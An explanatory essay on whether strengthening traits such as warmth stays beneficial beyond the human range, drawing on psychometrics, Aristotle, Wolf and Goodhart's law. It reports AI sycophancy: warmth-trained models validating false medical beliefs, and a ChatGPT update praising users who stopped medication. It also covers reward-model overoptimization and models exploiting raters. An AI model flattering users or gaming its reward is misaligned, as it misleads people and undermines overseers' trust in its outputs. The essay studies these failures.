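# Does More of a Virtue Stay Good Beyond the Human Range?

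## Traits, virtues and the human range

People who are more agreeable, empathetic and conscientious tend to be easier to live with and somewhat better at their work. People vary in these traits only within limits, but developers can train or adjust an AI system to show far more of a trait than any person does. It is an open question whether the trait would still do good at that level.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant in small steps to be friendlier. Before training and after each step, the same user, who is feeling low, writes that he thinks antibiotics will cure his cold. The original assistant replies that antibiotics act on bacteria and that viruses cause colds. After a few steps, it sympathises with him and then corrects him. After a few more, it still sympathises, but tells him he is right.

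The user is invented, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found the same pattern in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five language models to give warmer replies, then asked them factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a wrong belief to the question. When the question included a wrong belief, the warm versions' error rate was about 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the team works, a warm model was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack and said it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Warmth rose step by step during training, but the team compared accuracy at only two points, before training and after the second pass through the data. The experiment therefore shows that the warmer models were less accurate, but not how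 much warmth it took before accuracy began to fall.

### What the traits are and how psychologists measure them

A trait is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, and researchers can measure it and rank it from low to high. A virtue is a trait that is good to have. On some accounts, including Aristotle's, a virtue also includes the judgement to know when and how far to act on the trait.

Psychologists usually describe personality using five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They mostly measure these traits by asking people about themselves. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) introduced one of the commonly used questionnaires, which has 60 short statements, twelve for each trait. People rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale. According to *Personality and Well-Being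 Across and Within Relationship Status*, the agreeableness score combines compassion ("Is compassionate, has a soft heart"), respectfulness and trust, and the conscientiousness score combines organisation, productiveness and responsibility.

Some people agree with almost any statement. Soto and John therefore balanced each scale so that agreeing raises the score on half the statements and lowers it on the other half, which cancels out this tendency. They also compared the scores with ratings from people who knew the respondents.

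Empathy overlaps with the compassionate side of agreeableness but is not itself one of the Big Five traits. Questionnaires usually split it into empathic concern (feeling for someone in trouble) and perspective taking (working out how things look to someone else). Føllesdal and Soto (2022), in *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, found that scores on the adapted questionnaire correlated with both in the expected ways.

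The evidence that these traits are good is broad, but the correlations are modest. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences* pooled 142 meta-analyses (studies that themselves pool other studies) and found that agreeableness was associated with the desirable outcome for 93% of 275 variables. The average correlation was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022) reported correlations with performance at work and in education of 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.10 for agreeableness. These figures are averages across people who are mostly fairly ordinary, so they are weak evidence about the few at the top.

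### How far the human range goes

Psychologists express how unusual a score is in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. Roughly one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the average. A study of 300 people will probably include nobody that high, and a study of 1,000 will include one or two, which is too few to learn much from.

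"The human range" here means about three standard deviations either side of the average. This limit reflects what samples contain rather than any natural boundary. If agreeableness follows the bell curve, about eleven million people alive today are above this range.

Questionnaires reach their upper limit even sooner. *Depression, anxiety, and associated factors in patients with diabetes* quotes average agreeableness scores of 3.64 to 4.01 from 132,515 American adults, on a scale that stops at 5, with standard deviations of about 0.7. Someone who gives the most agreeable possible answer to every statement therefore scores less than two standard deviations above average. If agreeableness followed a bell curve, about 180 of those adults would be more than three standard deviations above average, but the questionnaire could not have distinguished them from others who were very agreeable.

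### How a language model gets its manner

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, from a large amount of mostly human writing. Because that writing is full of people talking, the model learns to produce many kinds of speaker. Developers then train it to produce one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of ideal replies written by people or existing models. The model then writes its own replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The model's manner, including how kind it is, comes from these examples and scores rather than from a level that developers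 set directly.

According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of a longer post by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), training refines a character, the Assistant, that stays roughly among the human-like characters the model already knew. If the theory is right, training for one trait usually brings others with it. Training for warmth would select a speaker who sounds warm, along with that speaker's other habits, and warm people often soften unwelcome truths. Ibrahim and colleagues started from much the same idea when they predicted that warmth would reduce accuracy. Anthropic is unsure how complete the theory is, and the theory offers the least guidance for a trait that goes beyond every character in the training text.

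The antibiotics case involves sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A model can be sycophantic even when it has the relevant facts. *When helpfulness backfires* examines medical cases in which models go along with false information because they put too much weight on being helpful. The best-known example outside the laboratory is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within days. According to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), users reported that the chatbot cheered on people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks it probably contributed to the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

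A developer can strengthen a trait in a model in three ways. The simplest is to add an instruction, such as "be warm", before the conversation. Training changes the model itself through further examples or feedback. Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

Whether a trait is set by instruction or by training matters when comparing results. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, reports that a character set by instruction breaks easily when someone tells the model to drop it, whereas a trained character persists. Ibrahim and colleagues tried both methods and found that instructing models to be warm produced the same kind of harm as training them to be warm, but the harm was weaker and less consistent. A weak result from instruction may therefore mean only that the instruction did not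 raise the trait very much.

### Three questions and three shapes

Asking whether more of a virtue stays good runs together three questions, and different evidence bears on each:

- Does the benefit turn down within the human range? Studies of people can answer this, at least in principle.
- What happens beyond that range? Hardly any people are there to study, so the evidence has to come from theory and from experiments on models.
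- Is the thing being raised the virtue, or only its outward signs?

The last of these changes how one reads the opening case. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the assistant to use expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validating phrases, and they measured warmth by patterns in the wording. One reader will conclude that the assistant became too kind. Another will answer that a kind assistant would have gently told the man about his antibiotics, and that the training only made the assistant sound kind. Both accept the same data but disagree about whether kindness includes caring how things turn out for the other person, and error rates alone cannot settle that.

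The relation between a trait and a benefit can take different shapes. It may rise steadily, so that each increase in the trait brings more benefit. It may level off, so that the gains from further increases shrink towards zero but the increases do no harm. Or it may form an inverted U, where the benefit peaks and then falls, so that increases past the peak do harm.

These shapes can be very hard to tell apart in data from people. The simplest inverted U is benefit = bx − cx², where x is the trait in standard deviations from the average and b and c are positive numbers. It peaks at x = b/(2c). Suppose the trait follows a bell curve, the peak is at four standard deviations, just outside the human range, and the trait correlates with the benefit at 0.2, about the figure for conscientiousness and performance. The straight-line effect then accounts for 4% of the variation in the benefit between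 people, and the bend accounts for about an eighth of one per cent. A study would need some 6,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the bend. If the benefit instead climbed in a straight line to the edge of the human range and then collapsed, no study of people within the range could predict the collapse from its data.

The shape of the curve also depends on which benefit is measured. OpenAI's early tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the sycophantic update liked it. Users' approval might well have kept rising with agreeableness past the point where more of it began to serve their interests less well.

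### No common scale for people and models

All of this assumes that one can say where a model sits relative to people. At present nobody can do that with any precision.

The obvious way to compare models with people is to give them the same personality questionnaires. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) found that most scores fell within the average human range, though some models scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions start out highly agreeable. Taken at face value, these results would place some ordinary assistants in the upper part of the human range before anyone tries to strengthen their traits.

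Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain why a model's score on a human personality test can't be taken at face value. If a model answers 4 to every statement on a five-point questionnaire, and half the statements are scored in reverse, it gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average of 3 looks like a moderate personality, even though the model ignored the content of the statements. A score can be interpreted the same way for people and models only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same true level of the trait would give the same distribution of answers.

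In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested how far models' answers reflect traits by giving a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and comparing the results with those of 20,993 people. Someone who worries a lot agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while someone who tends to agree with any statement agrees with both. Across the five traits, average scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated among people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated among models (+0.61 to +0.81). The researchers estimated that a bias towards one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, where for agreeableness and conscientiousness it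 was about the same as the median person's, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

Even a model that reads the statements carefully may describe itself wrongly. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 statements about things models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and compared the models' answers with 151 people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09. Ratings of behaviour are a better guide than self-descriptions, since the human raters and a panel of AI judges, who looked only at replies, agreed with each other at 0.51.

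Researchers set steering strength as a number, but the numbers can't be compared directly across models, traits or methods, because each multiplies an internal direction whose size and effect depend on all three. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the output turned to gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4, while *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used strengths of up to 2.5. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Persona Dosing* that the number "has no intrinsic behavioral meaning". They measured how the trait responded to their own strength setting, then used the results to find the setting that would produce a desired score. In a single model, reaching a score of 60 out of 100 took a setting of 1.22 for an "evil" persona, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for making things up.

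That procedure puts different settings on a common scale, but it does not show where they fall in the human range. The scores came from an AI judge rating model output, and no one knows how many human standard deviations a sycophancy score of 60 corresponds to. To find out, researchers would have to collect replies to the same messages from the model and from many people, have raters score them blind, and express the model's score in human standard deviations. The result would hold only for those messages and raters. It would also leave out constancy, which may be where models differ most from people. Even if no single reply is warmer than a person's, a model does not have bad days or run out of patience as a kind person does. It can be equally warm to every user at any hour, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025.

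For models, "more of a trait" mostly describes how versions rank against each other. An experimenter can show that one version is warmer than another and observe what else changes, but cannot yet tell at what point a model's warmth exceeds the human range.

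## Can there be too much of a virtue? The philosophical arguments

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have too much of a virtue, and much of the disagreement is about what a virtue includes. A person can have too much kindness if kindness is only warm feeling and a habit of acting on it, but it is hard to say what an excess would be if kindness also includes knowing when warmth will help.

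An ordinary case shows how the main views differ. A woman has spent three years writing a novel and plans to send it to literary agents next month. She asks a friend who has read it what he thinks. The dialogue is good, but the opening is dull and the plot stops making sense halfway through. He is fond of her and knows that hearing this will hurt her.

### Aristotle's doctrine of the mean

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a virtue of character as a settled state that leads someone to choose what is intermediate between too much and too little. The too much and too little are in feelings and actions. People can feel more or less fear, anger or pity than a situation calls for, and they can give away too much money or too little. Courage is the intermediate state for fear and confidence. A rash person has too much confidence, and a coward has too much fear and too little confidence.

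The intermediate is what a person with practical wisdom would choose, where practical wisdom is the ability to see what matters in a situation and work out what to do about it. No formula, such as taking the halfway point, gives the right amount. If ten pounds of food is too much and two pounds too little, a trainer will not automatically order six, because six might be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. The right amount also depends on the occasion, the other people involved, the motive and the manner.

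A virtue is therefore in the middle on one scale and at the top on another. Courage involves a moderate amount of confidence, but "with regard to what is best and right" it is an extreme, because no response is better than the right one. This is why Aristotle says there is no excess of courage or temperance. Someone with too much confidence does not have extra courage, because they have missed the right response, like an archer who shoots over the target.

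Aristotle's list of virtues includes friendliness, which is close to the virtue that developers train into assistants. *Compassion in the justification of physician-assisted dying* summarises the *Nicomachean Ethics* as placing friendliness between surliness and obsequiousness. On this view, a friend who tells the novelist that her book is wonderful is obsequious rather than too kind. The right reply depends on the circumstances. Here he should criticise the book, because she has asked and still has a month to fix the plot. If the book had come out yesterday, the same criticism would do her little good, and he might rightly keep most of it to himself.

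Aristotle holds that to act virtuously, a person must not only do the right thing but also know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. A reader who gives a writer exactly the right criticism because he enjoys deflating people is not kind, even though he has done what a kind person would do.

### The inverted U

Grant and Schwartz (2011), in *Too Much Of A Good Thing*, brought the doctrine into modern psychology. They took Aristotle to mean that people do best with intermediate levels of a virtue, and complained that psychologists had concentrated on the benefits of positive traits and overlooked their costs at high levels. They collected evidence of inverted Us across psychology and concluded that no positive trait is an unmixed good. Wiese (2019), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, draws on their paper to describe the worry that people with a great deal of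 self-control may restrain their feelings and behaviour needlessly and end up with rigid, bland lives.

Applied to the novel, this view predicts that kinder readers give more useful replies up to a point, after which more kindness makes the replies less useful. The least kind readers send the novelist a list of faults that leaves her unable to work, while the kindest tell her to send the book to the agents tomorrow.

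This is a reasonable prediction, but it goes beyond Aristotle in two ways. He applies the scale from too little to too much to feelings and actions, whereas Grant and Schwartz apply it to the virtue itself. He also gives no reason to expect the best level to be near the average person's. The right amount of food for the wrestler Milo would be far too much for most people, and the right amount of patience with a dying parent may be more than almost anyone manages. Even if every trait has a peak, we can't infer from the doctrine of the mean whether that peak falls within the human range.

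Aristotle's modern followers share some of Grant and Schwartz's complaint. *Virtues as protective factors for adolescent mental health* criticises positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, for having no golden mean and treating more of each virtue as better. The Aristotelians and Grant and Schwartz disagree mostly about what to call the thing that people can have too much of.

### Is "too much virtue" a measurement error?

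Ng and Tay (2020), in *Lost in Translation*, find the idea of too much virtue paradoxical, because if a virtue is the right amount, no one could have too much of it. They argue that psychologists' questionnaires measure general tendencies, such as how compassionate someone usually is, rather than virtue. A virtue consists in doing what is best in each situation, and some situations call for more compassion than others. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the argument, in *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, notes that a trait score treats this variation in behaviour as error.

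Suppose that on a ten-point scale of gentleness, the right level is 9 when a friend's father has just died and 5 when she asks about her novel. Three hypothetical people respond as shown below, and the last column gives each person's average squared distance from the right level.

| Person | After the death (9 is right) | About the novel (5 is right) | Average gentleness | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
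| Anna | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Carla | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Anna and Ben would get the same score on a questionnaire about how gentle they usually are, although Ben gets both situations right and Anna gets neither. Carla would score highest and do worst. The difference between Carla and Ben is that Ben can tell the two situations apart, but a researcher might conclude from these results that Carla has too much of a virtue.

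In general, if someone shows the same level *t* in every situation, the average squared miss is (*t* − *m*)² + *v*, where *m* is the average of the right levels and *v* is their variance, a measure of how much they differ between situations. As *t* rises, the person does better until *t* = *m* and then worse, so performance follows an inverted U. Changing *t* does not reduce *v*. In the example *m* is 7 and *v* is 4, so Anna has the best fixed level, 7, and her average squared miss is still 4.

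Ng and Tay are therefore right that an inverted U in a general tendency doesn't show that anyone has too much virtue. But the inverted U is still real, and Carla's friend still sends a broken novel to the agents. The curve for the general tendency is the one that matters to someone who can adjust only the general level, such as a developer who makes an assistant warmer in every conversation.

The reply may also save the virtue only by definition. If "virtue" means responding in the right way, then nobody can have too much virtue, just as nobody can put too much of the right amount of salt in a soup. This is true but doesn't help anyone work out what the right amount is.

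Curzer (2023), a philosopher who writes on Aristotle, gives two reasons not to define virtue as perfection. First, we ordinarily call someone courageous and temperate if he handles danger and pleasure well, even if he could improve and falls short in other parts of life. Second, if every virtuous person is already perfect, heroes can't be better than them, so the definition leaves no room for heroic virtue. Heroic virtue is the disposition to do great things in good circumstances, and good things in circumstances so bad that most people could be excused for failing.

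If Curzer is right, virtue comes in degrees, and "more of a virtue" can mean either a stronger tendency, like Carla's, or more reliable accuracy, like Ben's. Only the stronger tendency can go too far. *Courage, Justice, and Practical Wisdom as Key Virtues* takes a similar view, describing virtues as acquired traits that vary in strength between people but respond to the situation and follow practical wisdom. This view seems the most useful way to keep Aristotle's point without making it trivial, though it means that virtue can't be measured by strength alone.

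The reply also becomes an empirical claim if someone sets the standard in advance. Experienced editors could decide which comments on the novel would be best before anyone knew how it fared. Researchers could then check whether people whose comments came closer to that standard helped their friends more, and whether the benefit kept rising all the way to the standard.

McManus (2025), in *Virtue in Measurement*, uses Aristotle's theory to study conscientiousness and defines virtues as traits that promote happiness, well-being and the good of others. On that definition, researchers could test whether conscientiousness is a virtue by measuring its effects on people. Bajwa and Ng (2025), in *Character Virtues*, think psychologists neglect motive when they reduce virtue to stable traits or behaviour. Motive is harder to measure, since someone who praises a friend's novel may not know whether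 he does so out of affection or because he dreads an awkward evening.

### Kindness without honesty

A reader who praises the bad novel may have the right amount of kindness and too little honesty. If so, the fault is an imbalance between the two, and making him less kind would not correct it, because he would still flatter the author, only with less warmth.

Aristotle has a reason to expect such faults. In book VI of *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes natural virtue, the good dispositions that children and even animals can be born with, from virtue in the strict sense, which requires practical wisdom. Natural virtue without reason can do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight may fall heavily. A stronger body would fall harder, which suggests why more of a good disposition can be dangerous. People can have one natural virtue and lack another, but someone with practical wisdom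 has all the strict virtues together, because he uses the same judgement to work out how to be kind and to recognise when kindness requires the truth. Philosophers call this the unity of the virtues.

Few people seem to fit the strong version. Most of us know someone who is brave and unkind, and Curzer's partly virtuous man is familiar. It is easier to accept a weaker version, in which how much good a trait does depends on which other traits come with it. This version can be tested. If flattery occurs because kindness exceeds honesty, raising both should be safe even where raising kindness alone is not. Adding honesty will help less if the cause is too much kindness in itself. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warmer made more errors, but the training did nothing to protect honesty, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

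Balance does not remove every conflict. *Uncertainty tolerance in healthcare* discusses work by the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe, who point out that different virtues can support incompatible responses, and that a single virtue can support several. It might be kind to spare the novelist now, or to spare her twenty rejections in the spring. Honesty requires him not to call the plot sound, but doesn't settle whether he should list all forty problems or the three that matter. Tact resolves much of this, but not all, since gentle wording doesn't change the fact that the book isn't ready.

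### Wolf's moral saints

Wolf (1982) argues in *Moral Saints* that having all the moral virtues, in balance and to the highest degree, would still not be the best way for a person to be. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and describes two kinds. The Loving Saint is happy when others are happy and helps them gladly. The Rational Saint wants the same things as everyone else but gives them up out of duty.

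Part of Wolf's argument is that someone who spends every hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand. No one needs any particular one of these, but a life without anything of the kind looks barren. Wolf also argues that some good qualities conflict with being a saint. A sarcastic wit depends on a certain resignation about human faults, whereas a saint should look for the best in people and try to improve them. A saint also has to be "very, very nice", and Wolf worries that such a person will be humourless or bland.

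Wolf accepts that we dislike saints partly because they show up our own failings. But she argues that wit, taste and skill are good qualities that we are right to admire, so their absence is a real loss. She also doesn't think it would help to follow Aristotle and count style or creativity as part of morality, because no small set of ideals could cover all the good ways to live, and we hope that people will love some things for reasons other than moral ones. Wolf allows that the saint is morally better than the rest of us, but denies that it is always better to be morally better.

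Wolf's saint is very reluctant to judge people negatively and careful not to offend, so he would probably talk to the novelist about the manuscript's dialogue and not mention its broken plot. He may not even notice the problem, because he has had no time for fiction. The novelist would get more help from someone who has read novels for pleasure for thirty years and is a little unkind about the bad ones.

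Adams (1984) replies in *Saints* that real saints are nothing like Wolf's picture of them. He says that saints such as Gandhi and Jesus have offended many people by being very truthful instead of very nice. Such a saint would tell the novelist about the plot. Adams thinks Wolf's picture comes from the mistaken assumption that a perfectly good person must make every act as good as possible. Someone who takes a nap when she could have been examining her conscience is not morally worse for it. Albert Schweitzer kept and played a piano at his hospital in Africa, and nobody thinks less of him for it. Adams considers sainthood religious and says that saints take part in God's interests, which include beauty as well as morals.

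Adams's reply to Wolf is convincing about niceness. Caring as much as possible about other people's welfare gives no reason to flatter them, and often gives a reason not to. The reply is weaker against the argument about time, since Adams grants that a Gandhi could hardly also have been a great painter. His examples are also biased toward saints whom others found magnetic, since any dull ones have presumably been forgotten. On the central point, he agrees with Wolf that morality, in her sense of concern for others, is too narrow to deserve someone's whole devotion.

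Much of Wolf's case concerns what the saint's own life lacks, such as time to read Victorian novels or improve a backhand. The argument about time is weak for an AI system that doesn't play tennis and has already read the novels. Her worry that the saint would be bland applies more easily, because users are worse off if an assistant trained to avoid giving offence loses its wit or its willingness to say that a book is bad.

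### Too many people with the same virtue

A trait can also do harm by being too common. *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them* (Daily Nous, 2024) starts from the economist Keynes's paradox of thrift: when every household saves prudently, people buy less and the economy suffers. It argues that virtues such as open-mindedness and proper deference to others can likewise become vices when too many people in a group have them. If the novelist belongs to a writing group of ten, and each member who doubts the plot defers to the nine who seem to like it, she may never hear about the problem, even if no member is unusually deferential.

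This kind of excess doesn't require any individual to go beyond the human range. A reader who is slightly too encouraging about a draft does limited damage when the next reader is harsh. But one AI assistant with one manner can replace many different advisers, and then the same slight excess may go uncorrected.

### Can a language model have a virtue at all?

For Aristotle, virtue requires a firm character as well as suitable behaviour, and it is doubtful that a language model has one. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that models have something like emotions in a limited sense. Researchers have found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changing them altered how often the model was sycophantic. Zare calls this functional emotion and argues that character needs three further things:

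- **Stakes of its own.** Something must matter to the system's continued working, as a draining battery does to a robot, rather than just appear as words in its input.
- **A continuous history.** Past events must change how it responds. Looking them up in a stored log is not enough.
- **An integrated sense of itself.** Its values must belong to a lasting self-model that a new prompt can't simply replace.

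By this standard, a model that flatters the novelist has nothing to regret afterwards. Zare cites evidence that the values models express become less stable as conversations lengthen, and that researchers can adjust a model's traits from outside. Zare infers that a model's persona is closer to a setting than to a commitment. Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. According to Zare, Constantinescu and Crisp hold that robotic AI can't literally be virtuous because it lacks right feeling, choice and practical wisdom. Noller treats artificial character as a useful way to describe how people build human commitments into a system.

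Zare admits to arguing for the three conditions without showing that they are necessary. The requirement for stakes is the easiest to doubt, since it isn't obvious that a reader needs anything like a battery to give sound advice about a plot. Zare also proposes a test in which researchers would push a model's internal state away from its usual course for a sustained period, stop, and see whether appropriate behaviour returns without a reminder. They would compare it with a model that behaves the same way in ordinary tests but only because of its instructions. If the behaviour returned, that would be evidence of a stable disposition, though not of a good one, since vices can be stable too.

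Zare distinguishes how a system interprets a situation from how it acts on that interpretation, and places part of practical wisdom in the interpretation. This distinction is useful even to someone who thinks the question of character is irrelevant. An assistant that praises the bad novel may be too eager to please, or it may have mistaken a request for criticism for a request for encouragement. The reply could be identical in both cases, but making the assistant less warm would address only the eagerness.

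## Why a measured trait can stop tracking what is good when pushed further

Nearly all the evidence that kindness or conscientiousness does good comes from people with ordinary amounts of these traits. Predicting the effects of far larger amounts requires extrapolation, which means extending a pattern beyond the data behind it. Such a prediction can be badly wrong even when the pattern fits the data well. The risk is greater when the data contain only a proxy for the good, a measurable stand-in such as a warmth rating.

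### An invented example of extrapolation

Suppose the benefit of a trait follows the simplest kind of inverted U, 0.20*z* − 0.03*z*², where *z* is the trait in standard deviations from the average and the benefit is also in standard deviations. With these invented numbers, the benefit peaks at *z* = 3.33, and about 4 people in 10,000 score higher. The benefit is back to zero at *z* = 6.67. At *z* = 8 it is −0.32, the same as for a person 1.33 standard deviations below average on the trait.

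A second invented curve, 0.67(1 − e^(−0.3*z*)), has the same slope and the same bend at the average, but it levels off at 0.67 and never turns down.

| Trait (*z*) | Benefit if it peaks and falls | Benefit if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 6.67 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | −0.32 | 0.61 |

The curves never differ by more than 0.03 within two standard deviations of the average, a range that includes 95% of people. At *z* = 8 they differ by 0.93, and a developer who relied on the wrong curve would build a harmful system while expecting a very good one.

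More data from people would help only slowly. Detecting any bend takes thousands of people, and telling these two curves apart would take about 120,000 if the trait follows a bell curve, because only about 50 of them would be past the peak. Even if researchers knew that the curve was quadratic, a sample of 5,000 people would give their estimate of the 0.03 coefficient a margin of error of about 0.02 either way, so the peak could be anywhere from about 2 to about 9 standard deviations above the mean. Researchers can therefore use data from people to find a turning point well inside the human range, but they can learn little from it about *z* = 8.

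### Goodhart's law, and a proxy that disappoints

The example assumed that researchers could measure the benefit itself. Usually they can't, so developers train on a proxy. The usual warning about this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

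*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four different failures that the law covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant first set these out in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. All but the regressional one can make having more of a trait harmful.

The regressional version requires only noise. Suppose a company picks replies by a warmth rating that equals how much good the reply does plus random error. A reply with a very high rating is probably good, but random error probably raised its rating too. If the rating and the good both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, a reply rated *z* standard deviations above average does *r* × *z* standard deviations more good than average, on average. With *r* = 0.5, replies rated +4 average +2 of good, and replies rated +8 average +4. The gap between the rating and the good keeps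 widening, but the average good keeps rising. The highest-rated reply is still the best choice, though the company would be wrong to expect it to do as much good as its rating suggests.

Lewis (2014) explored a consequence of this in *Why the tails come apart*. Tall men tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest men are not the best players. Similarly, a graph in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) shows that people with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. Lewis thinks extreme traits often have hidden drawbacks, but shows that even without them, the people who rank highest on one measure would not usually rank highest on the other.

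Lewis's illustration uses intelligence, conscientiousness and wealth, but the same reasoning applies to kindness. Suppose that how much a friend helps depends equally on kindness and judgement, that the two are unrelated, and that more of either always helps. For every ten people who are more than four standard deviations above average in kindness, more than 400 are more than three above. About ten of those 400 will also be more than two standard deviations above average in judgement, and each of them will help more than someone at +4 in kindness with average judgement. The most helpful friend will therefore probably be very kind but not the kindest, even though more kindness is always better.

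The argument concerns only who comes top, and Lewis is clear that a 6′11″ stranger is still a better bet at basketball than a 6′4″ one. So if nobody on a list of the best carers or colleagues has the highest kindness score, that is not evidence of an inverted U. A trade-off among people already selected for success is not evidence of one either. One commenter on the post pointed out that if you keep only the top corner of a scatter plot, two qualities that go together in the population can look opposed (Berkson's paradox). For example, in a hospital that hires only people who are strong on kindness and judgement combined, the kindest staff may well have the worst judgement, even though kindness did not cause it.

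Lewis also overstates how close the link is in one example. The post correctly says that at a correlation of 0.5, someone at +4 on the trait should be at about +2 on the outcome. But Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-square and takes it to mean that the trait explains half the variation between people, when it explains a quarter. Correlations between personality and outcomes are much lower than 0.5, so the people highest on a trait are less likely to have the best outcomes than the post implies.

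The larger limit is that Lewis describes choosing among people who already exist, while a developer changes one system. For the developer, it matters whether the system's judgement stays the same as its kindness increases, and the toy model assumes that it does.

### How a proxy can mislead

In the extremal version of Goodhart's law, the relation between the proxy and the good changes outside the range where people have observed it. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, so he would have been a poor basketball player. Height helps ordinary tall men play basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder that had other effects too.

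Manheim and Garrabrant divide this version in two. In what they call model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the formula people fitted to it omits terms that are tiny in the observed range and dominate far outside it. A researcher who fits a straight line to the invented curve above makes this mistake. In a change of regime, the relation itself is different past some boundary, and data from below the boundary can't reveal the change, however carefully researchers analyze it. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. The breakdown of a model's output under very strong steering is a more obvious example.

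A hard limit on what is possible can also make the good fall as the proxy rises. The 2017 post gives a mathematical example in which the two are correlated, but no option's combined distance from the average can exceed a fixed limit. Suppose that limit is five standard deviations, so the squares of the two scores can't add up to more than 25. An option that scores 4 on the proxy can still score up to 3 on the good. One that scores 4.9 on the proxy can't reach 1 on the good, and one that scores the maximum of 5 must score exactly 0. Someone searching for ever higher proxy scores first finds options that are better in both respects, then options with slightly higher proxy scores and much less of the good. A reply of limited length is a rough equivalent, since sentences of reassurance leave less room for the correction.

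The causal version arises when someone raises the proxy by some means other than increasing the good. People who care about someone tend to speak warmly to them, so warm words are a sign of care among people. Training a model to use warm words doesn't necessarily add any care. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on empathetic phrasing and found that they made more errors, which may be a result of this problem rather than an excess of kindness. If so, the harm could begin at an ordinary level of measured warmth, because the correlation between warm words and care came from people who acquired their warmth in the usual way.

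The adversarial version requires someone who knows what the proxy is and has other aims, such as an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height. A model that can work out what its raters reward could exploit them in the same way.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a proxy can be pushed before it does harm. Their proxy was a reward model, a language model trained on comparisons between pairs of replies to predict which one people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they either selected replies that the small models scored highly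 or trained a language model to produce such replies, and scored the results with the large model.

They optimized the language model's replies against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model generates *n* replies and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, repeated training makes high-scoring replies more likely. They measured how far each method had moved the model with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is under the new model than under the original. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Their formulas use its square root, *d*.

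In both cases the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. For one prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 replies was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the proxy scored it much higher while the large model scored it much lower. Results on single questions are noisy, so the pattern is clear only when averaged over many.

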